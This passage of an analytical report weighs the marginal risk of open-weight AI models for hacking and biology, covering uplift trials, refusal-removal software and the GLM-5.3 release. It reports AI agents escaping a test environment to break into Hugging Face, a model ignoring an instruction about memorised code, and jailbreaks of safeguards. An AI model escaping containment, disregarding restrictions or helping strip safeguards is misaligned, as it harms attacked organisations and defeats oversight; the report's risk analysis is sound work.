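The delay gained by withholding a model's weights depends on the developer. For a leading closed developer, it is roughly the time open models take to catch up. Moonshot would have gained less by withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the delay would have lasted only until another company released an equally capable open model. An open developer should therefore consider its lead over the next open developer, which may be only weeks.

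The delay itself prevents some harm, but often not much. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a release would add 0.3 successful attacks a year. A five-month delay would prevent 0.125 attacks. If defenders use those months to halve the extra danger permanently, they would prevent another 0.15 attacks every year afterwards, so most of the benefit would come from their preparation.

Anthropic tried to use the time in this way when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before malicious actors had a similar model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, the open model that Anthropic considers comparable, came out in August.

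Finding flaws doesn't protect users until the repairs reach them, and published repairs can help attackers by showing where the flaws are. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. After more than $100,000 of preparatory work, the model could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to attack each of six consecutive versions, for about $1,000 a version. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

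The time also helps defenders less if they cannot use the best models. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, which shut out defenders in other countries. Saxe thinks such restrictions are a mistake. He wants security teams and their suppliers to get the strongest models quickly, even if some attackers also get access, because the provider can at least watch what those attackers do.

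Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, doubts that the head start mattered so much. In October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He expected more incidents, but not a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the claim but admits to being nervous about it, and says that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps to doing harm.

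GLM-5.3's quiet first weeks are weak evidence of what would have happened if it had been released in April. By August, defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, so attackers with the open model faced better-prepared targets than they would have in the spring. Months of warning also help more in some fields than in others. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and no software update protects people from a new pathogen.

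## Judging how much a published attack tool adds

An attack tool is software, a method or a specialised model that helps people carry out attacks or remove safeguards. Researchers, hobbyists and security firms publish many of these tools, often arguing, as developers do for open weights, that the danger already exists. A tool's marginal risk, like a model's, depends on the baseline, and the right baseline differs between kinds of tool.

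### Three kinds of tool and their baselines

Software that removes safeguards turns an ordinary open-weight model into an uncensored variant. It adds no knowledge to the model, so the first comparison is with the variants people can already download. If a good variant of the same model exists, the software adds very little for someone who only wants to use one. It adds more when no variant exists yet, for example on the day a model is released or when a company has adapted a model privately. In those cases, the comparison is with removing the safeguards by hand, which used to take expertise.

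AI attack tools let a language model run commands, read the results and choose the next step. A fair test of how much such a tool adds compares it with the same model in an ordinary coding agent and with conventional security tools, such as vulnerability scanners and Metasploit, a long-established collection of ready-made attack code. Without these comparisons, a tool can look impressive even if it takes an hour to find what a free scanner finds in a minute. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed papers on AI security agents and found that only 36% included a comparison with non-AI tools and 12% a comparison with humans.

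A specialised attack model is a model that somebody has trained further in a harmful skill. Its baseline is the parent model with the refusals removed. The parent as released may score badly only because it refuses, so comparing the attack model with it would confuse willingness with skill. The comparison should also include the best general model that the same attacker could run. For instance, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, the result still scored slightly below the general-purpose o3.

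### How to measure uplift

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, give both groups the same task and time, and compare their results. What the trial measures depends on what the comparison group can use. If that group has only web search, the trial measures what AI adds to the internet. Researchers who want to measure what one more tool adds have to give the comparison group the best tool already available.

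Comparing a model's answers with those of experts is weaker evidence. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A novice may be unable to write a precise question or recognise a wrong answer, as an expert can.

Benchmarks involve no people, but they are good for comparing tools under equal conditions. An evaluator can keep the model fixed and change only the attack software around it. The software can have a large effect, judging by the GLM model's very different CyberGym scores in two set-ups.

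Cost per success is the weakest measure on its own. It becomes informative when compared with the cost of getting the same result another way. For example, a new tool that costs $20 per successful attack doesn't lower the cost if an older tool could do the same for $5. The figure also leaves out the skill of the person running the attack.

### Five human trials

Three of the main recent trials concern biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt safe tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes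 a trial the company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. People without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3.

The other two concern hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at RAND for Britain's AI Security Institute. People of different skill levels attempted three complete simulated attacks with or without AI models. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 pairs of people with similar experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Each person had eight hours to attack a practice network, and one person in each pair could use a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight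 model.

| Trial | People | With the AI tested | Comparison group | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% (internet only) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% (internet only) | Odds 4.16 times as high, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Reflection | 20 | Average score of 0.4 (Beam) | 6.6 (Kimi K3) | Not significant; both medians were zero |
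| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Novices' completion of the easiest attack was 18 points higher | No AI | Estimates for complete attacks were generally not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 | 65% reached the internal network | 15% (no AI) | Only one practice network |

### Biology: large gains on screen, small ones at the bench

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the most carefully designed of the five. They registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. But the tasks were so hard that only four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core sequence. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

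The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, and other measures suggest one. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

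One explanation for the modest effect is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found another reason. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of question. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with current models could show a larger effect.

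In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI, which is a big effect. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so novices weren't getting all they could from them.

People with AI did no better on one of the eight sets of tasks, scoring 0.534 against 0.582 for people without it. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper on which that task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper, although an accidental gap in the instructions also affected the task. A tool that helps someone starting from a search engine a good deal may therefore add nothing for someone who already has the right document.

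Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, the most relevant baseline for a release decision because it was already available to anyone. But the trial was far too small to show a reliable difference between them. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros fit that conclusion, but the trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure how much either model adds to what novices can do with only the internet. In a separate test, Beam refused about 63% of requests linked to catastrophic biological harm. If it also refused during the trial, its low scores partly reflect a safeguard that users can remove.

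These results differ partly because they measure different stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Even a large laboratory uplift would not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is a judgment, but it allows for everything else an attacker has to get right.

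### Hacking: a result that lasted a few months

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the gain from AI was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started.

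By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer agents had made it out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone able to install the agent could do the same. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the trial with novices.

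In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. An old result can therefore greatly understate what a tool adds, or overstate it if the comparison tools have also improved.

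The trial by Yu and colleagues is the most relevant to open-weight models. The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, and scores averaged 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without it. Running alone, the agent scored 76, above the average for either group, but it never got into the internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people using the agent did. Skill still mattered a lot, since the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI.

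The researchers chose the DeepSeek model partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Software that removes refusals would therefore have had few to remove from this model for this kind of work.

Studies disagree about who benefits most. The RAND trial hints that novices do. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a 1,078-team competition run by the training company Hack The Box. But only 120 teams used AI agents, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that, in another competition, people who knew little about hacking but were good at using AI achieved competitive scores. "Novice" may therefore be too broad a category, since someone can be new to hacking but practised with AI.

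*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a case study of one student without hacking experience who used an AI attack framework. It can show how a beginner works with such a tool, but it is weak evidence of uplift because one participant and no comparison group aren't enough to measure how much the tool adds.

### "It was already possible"

People who publish attack tools often say the tools add little because the same result was already possible. The developer of the removal software released in late 2025 made a related argument to NPR, comparing AI models to search engines and saying that criminal use follows from their being tools.

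Whether an attack was already possible depends on who is attempting it. A skilled hacker could always have completed RAND's harder challenges, so the 2026 agent only saves that person time. The people in the trial mostly couldn't complete them in eight hours, even with a chatbot, so the agent gives them a new ability. If a publisher argues that experts could already do what a tool does, that doesn't show how much the tool adds for everyone else.

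A tool that makes an attack cheaper can matter even when it gives nobody a new ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a small company's network earns a criminal $1,000 on average but takes $4,000 of an expert's time. The attack is possible, but hardly anyone tries it because it loses money. A tool that does the job for $50 makes it profitable to attack any such company. In the marginal risk formula, the tool has mainly increased the share of actors who try.

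Ready-made tools helped unskilled attackers long before AI. Sperisen and colleagues point out that these attackers, known as script kiddies, used to depend on code written by better programmers. An AI agent can now write such code on demand, so they no longer have to wait for somebody to publish it.

A publisher can reasonably argue that an attack tool adds little if the same people could already get the same result about as easily, or if the step it makes easier was never the obstacle. A program that writes scam emails slightly faster adds almost nothing if free chatbots write them in seconds. A better written plan for a biological weapon may add little if hardly anyone can carry it out. The publisher has to show which of these applies. Defenders may also gain from the tool, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests measuring only attack leave this out.

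### The removal software of November 2025

Before November 2025, making an uncensored variant required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a developer released software that does it with a single command. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do work once done by a senior data scientist.

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original variants a month for 22 months, then about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055.

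Both comparisons need adjusting. The producer figures appear to be running totals, which can only go up, so a fairer measure is the rate of new producers, which rose from about 29 a month to about 92. The figure of 89 variants is an average over nearly two years, so if output was growing during that time, the rate just before November was higher.

In early 2026, 54% of variants were made with the software. Applied to the average of 338 a month, that share would leave about 155 made in other ways, well above the old average, so production may have been rising anyway. But 10a Labs could not identify the method for 21% of all original variants, and for another 17% it knew only the general technique. Some of those 155 probably came from the new software too.

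The timing is the best evidence that the software had an effect. No variants made with it appeared in October, but 132 appeared in November, more than half of that month's output. Its users were also less likely to publish only one variant (49%, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning). One user published variants of 72 model families in 79 days. The software very likely made the work easier.

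A before-and-after comparison still can't show how large the effect is. Some people who used the software would otherwise have used an older method, so counting everything made with it overstates its contribution. New base models also came out during those months, giving people more to uncensor. A better study would also count ordinary fine-tuned models on the same platform over the same months. If their number had also nearly quadrupled, the software would explain little of the increase in uncensored models.

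The comparison is more conclusive for applications built on uncensored variants. Their growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the software existed, so the software can't have caused the acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it.

On this evidence, the software greatly lowered the cost and skill needed to make a variant. It probably helped people who only wanted to use one much less, since they could already choose from thousands. Those users gained most with newly released models, where the wait for a variant could become very short. People can also now make a variant without a platform knowing.

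How much a published attack tool adds to harm depends on how much refusals were holding people back. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts to get past it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards. On those tasks, refusals slowed people down somewhat but rarely stopped them. Refusals may stop more of the people who openly ask for help with a crime, a group neither study could examine.

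### When to publish

Security teams need attack tools to find weaknesses before criminals do. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testers who used AI reported an average of 15.3 valid findings each, compared with 5.6 for those without it. But 15 of the 20 testers with AI also went beyond the targets they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts in total, and the other group made eight. So a tool like this can cause harm even when its users mean well.

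Publishing removal software also warns developers what will happen to their next open-weight model, and it gives small laboratories a cheap way to begin worst-case testing.

Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and wait for a fix before they publish. This works for a hosted model, but a developer can't fix copies of weights that are already public, so a delay protects only future models. Researchers may also be able to give a warning without publishing the whole tool. They can report that a safeguard failed, and how often, while giving the working software only to the developer and trusted testers.

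The teams that ran the biology trials took different precautions. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of Hong and colleagues' trial and authorised publication. Two organisations that funded the trial each had a seat on the board. Zhang and colleagues published combined results without operational detail, and argued that withholding the evidence would hinder good policy. Reflection left several important steps out of its scoring guide so that nobody could use it as instructions.

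Leaving something out of a publication protects people only if readers can't easily reconstruct it. Some developers of biological tools withhold parts of their methods to limit misuse, so AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct what is missing. As these agents improve, a detailed paper may come to reveal nearly as much as the software would.

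An author or reviewer should be able to answer these questions before an attack tool comes out:

1. Who could already get this result, using which tools, and at what cost in money, time and skill?
2. Did the tests include the best current alternative, with the same model, budget and time? For removal software, that means existing variants. For attack software, it includes conventional security tools.
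3. Does the tool give anyone a new ability? If it only makes an attack cheaper, how many more people would find that attack worth trying?
4. How old is the evidence, and have better models come out since?
5. Can anyone repair the weakness, and have they had time to do so?
6. Do defenders need the tool itself, or would the findings be enough?
7. Could an AI agent rebuild whatever the author leaves out?
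8. Does the tool keep to the targets its user has permission to attack?

An author who can't answer the first two questions has no basis for saying that the tool adds little. Publishing the findings first and the software later, if at all, is then safer, because the author can still release the software after better tests but can't take it back once it's out.

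## A test case: the release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually strong at attacking software, and said it would delay publishing the weights by about two weeks to work on safety. Government testers in three countries, a rival developer and an independent security firm examined this model or the open models that came just before it. Their results provide a single case against which to check several arguments about open release.

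### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing the model within days.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's long first stage on general text. Z.ai rewarded the model for completing tasks in simulated workspaces, including some that involved finding security flaws. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, explains that Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws but did not intend such a large gain in exploiting them. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack, such as making a browser run a program the attacker chose.

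Z.ai's own scores show a larger gain in exploiting flaws than in triggering them. GLM-5.3 triggered known flaws in 84.5% of CyberGym's tasks, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39.

Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, others could have trained the model further in the same way, though few had the resources. Z.ai needed so many practice environments that it had AI agents build some of them. But a state with a good AI laboratory might manage it, and Z.ai announced the stronger version less than two months after publishing GLM-5.2. Testers who had examined GLM-5.2 only as released would have badly underestimated how capable further training could make it.

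### What the delay was for

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own services from the day of the announcement. Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company wanted time for more security checks and stronger safeguards. At first, Z.ai offered the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to selected partners and verified users.

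The protections Z.ai listed were systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so this praise came from a collaborator. The precedent still has some value, because a developer that has once accepted safety as a reason to wait will find it harder to dismiss that reason next time.

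Training is the only one of the three protections that comes with the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people would use or modify the model after publication.

Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the safeguards in those two weeks, the released model did not reliably refuse to attack computers. Fasano and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic used simple methods to get around its refusals in simulated tests, succeeding between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave the officially released model 13 attack scenarios and that it refused none of them.

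The delay could also have helped by giving defenders time to repair flaws. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a website for disclosing flaws and said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This work is useful, but the total doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and it includes flaws found by earlier GLM models.

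Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough for Firefox or Chrome to ship two weekly updates, but too short for most other software to ship one. Withholding GLM-5.3 altogether would have delayed attackers longer, but only until a stronger open model came out. Moonshot released the next one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as open weights in November, 11 to 15 weeks after Z.ai's announcement. If Moonshot had kept to the same schedule, that is roughly the longest delay Z.ai could have imposed.

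During the two weeks when Z.ai held back the full GLM-5.3 model on security grounds, people could already download GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with some of the same abilities. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with the full model's 753 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published Flash's weights and lists the full model's as still to come. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that summarises AI news automatically.

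### How soon uncensored variants appeared

Uncensored variants of GLM-5.3 were circulating by 30 September, according to the same summary in Le Fil IA, which draws on an article in The Decoder. The full model's weights had been due around 28 August, so the first variant took about a month at most. It may have taken much less, since people can now remove refusals with a single command, but no firm date is known.

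The number of uncensored variants is also unclear. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but it doesn't separate uncensored copies from ordinary ones. The model's size limits who can run it. Compressed to four bits per weight, the full model still takes up about 377 gigabytes, many times the memory of a desktop graphics card. Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, which would fit on two of the eight data-centre processors that Saxe counted for GLM-5.2.

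The date of the first uncensored variant is not very important for hacking, because someone who frames a request as ordinary security work can already get help from the official version. Removing refusals makes more difference to someone who states a criminal purpose outright, or who asks about a subject such as biology, where the official version may refuse more often.

### What the US and British governments measured

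The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This fits the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models that Britain's AISI measured that summer.

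CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways. It first gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then had the model work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. A safeguard that responds to stated intentions will stop only people who state a malicious purpose.

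GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the safeguards only with prompts. It did not test a version with the refusals removed, though it could have made one, since it ran the model from downloaded weights on its own servers. The omission probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because the model was not refusing those tasks, but it matters more for biology. CAISI also did not train the model in harmful skills, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the assessment was not a worst-case test.

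Two weeks later, on 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published preliminary results from a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the results came out in time to help people decide how to prepare. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

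The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That conclusion was reasonable for Kimi K3, but it did not apply to GLM-5.3, the article's subject, for which Z.ai had already published a far higher ExploitBench score.

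| Model | ExploitBench score, Z.ai | ExploitBench score, government testers in July |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4% and 24%, in separate tests |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | – |

Z.ai and CAISI did not score the benchmark exactly the same way, but their results differ by at most three points on the two models they both tested. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is therefore probably close to what CAISI would have measured. That would put the model just below Claude Mythos Preview and well below the best closed models of August.

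CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). That finding agrees with Z.ai's claim about the size of the improvement.

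### Anthropic's study and its commercial interest

On 29 September Anthropic published the study that drew the most attention. GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Fasano and colleagues concluded that attackers now had access to abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders since April, and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

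The difference between 50 and 56 successes could be due to chance. Both models failed about seven times in eight, but an attacker can fail in private and try again for little money, as the $20.40 attack on Chrome suggests. If that price covers only the successful run, the average cost per success would be higher. Even so, an attacker might not be able to keep up with Chrome's updates. Ament and colleagues tried to turn Chrome's published fixes into attacks with GLM-5.3 and failed.

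Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that cost far more than Z.ai's. Evidence that a cheap open rival is dangerous could put off customers or encourage governments to restrict it. This interest does not make the exploit counts wrong, and Z.ai's own scores also place GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. But both companies gain if people think the model is powerful, since Z.ai was advertising its abilities and Anthropic was warning about them. The findings from CAISI and the Japanese institute are less open to this concern because neither sells a model.

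The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not work on safeguarded Claude models. But Anthropic chose the techniques, and a company has usually defended its own products against the techniques it knows about. Someone else might have chosen techniques that work on Claude. The evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak does not depend on this comparison, because Irregular met no refusals.

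### Irregular's evaluation and memorised code

Irregular's 13 scenarios require a model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, though the leading closed models did better. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 used one compromised application to get into internal services, built alternative connections through the network, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

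Counting a scenario as a success if at least one attempt works is a lenient way to judge whether a product is dependable, but it is a fair way to judge what a patient attacker could do, since an attacker can keep trying. Even by this standard, no attempt succeeded in ten of the 13 scenarios.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the other scores. In a separate set of tests, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen many such programs in training and could reproduce parts of the original code from memory, which makes a planted change easier to spot. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes by giving the first clue and sometimes only by supporting a finding the model had already reached.

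This weakens Z.ai's claim to lead the world on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real programs. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 there by less than one point, and slightly better recall could account for that. However, Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so recall could explain GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 on exploitation only if GLM-5.3 recalls far more than GLM-5.2. Recall also would not help with previously unreported flaws, such as those Z.ai says its models found in the Linux kernel.

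In another test, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A company using the model for defence would have to watch for this more closely than an attacker would, because an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore another, such as a limit on which machines it can access.

### What GLM-5.3 added to the baseline

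Z.ai's decision in August should be judged against the best open model that attackers could already get, which for developing exploits was Kimi K3. The argument that an equivalent was already available fails for exploits, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench to Kimi K3's 32.2% and solved 130 ExploitGym tasks to Kimi K3's 70. The argument nearly holds for finding known flaws, because Kimi K3 had already scored 80.0% on CyberGym to GLM-5.3's 84.5%. Assessing "hacking" as a single capability would have hidden that the release made the most difference to exploit development.

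GLM-5.3 gave attackers an ability that was already months old but that they had not been able to use freely. Some closed models were stronger throughout this period, but OpenAI and Anthropic made organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits. Attackers could run a private copy of GLM-5.3 without registering or being monitored.

All these tests measure the model's ability, not its uplift. Saxe argued after the release of GLM-5.2 that looking at one task at a time understates the uplift. He thinks no single task holds most criminal groups back, and that an agent that helps a little with each stage of an attack, and lets one person supervise several break-ins, could change their business more than a better exploit would. His argument is plausible, but ExploitBench can't test it. A trial like the one by Yu and colleagues, with GLM-5.3 in one group and Kimi K3 in the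 other, would come much closer to testing it.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The clearest recorded benefit to a defender came from the earlier model, GLM-5.2. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but the models' guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

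Investigating a breach means reading malicious code and working out what an intruder did, which a safeguard can misclassify as planning an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic run registration schemes for security work that are meant to solve this problem, but a company facing an emergency may not have registered. Using a local model also keeps the records of the breach away from an outside provider, which in this case might have been the company whose agents had broken in.

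Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had reason to publicise the story, but the help was still real. This kind of benefit counts in the last term of the marginal risk formula, the harm that defenders prevent. The case supports the release of GLM-5.2 more than that of GLM-5.3, because the older model was enough for Hugging Face. A defender who only needs to understand an attack gains less from a model that is twice as good at building exploits than a team that wants to know whether a flaw in its own product is exploitable. The case also shows that an ordinary open-weight model can meet some of the demand for AI that refuses less, without anybody removing its safeguards.

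### Looking for attacks

Three days after the announcement of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Lambert disagreed in October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, pointing to GLM-5.3's quiet first month.

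The "Black October" disclosures, which included flaws in the programming language PHP, seemed at first to support Brockman. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models. A theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed within days.

None of this is good evidence about GLM-5.3. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Disclosures also increase when defenders have better models, since people often report flaws so that others can repair them. Lambert notes that thefts from cryptocurrency firms are a poor indicator of new harm because large ones occurred long before capable open models existed. He reads reports of strain on emergency response teams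 as a sign that the system was working, but they could equally be a sign that it was close to its limit.

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists many recent incidents as of 30 November, including a $6.34 billion loss at Binance, breaches at several software companies and a tampered version of a widely used AI programming tool. The paper does not attribute any of them to GLM-5.3, and some were not attacks, such as a failed router upgrade at the US aviation authority. The closest reported case involves other software. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but they reported it before Z.ai had published the full GLM-5.3.

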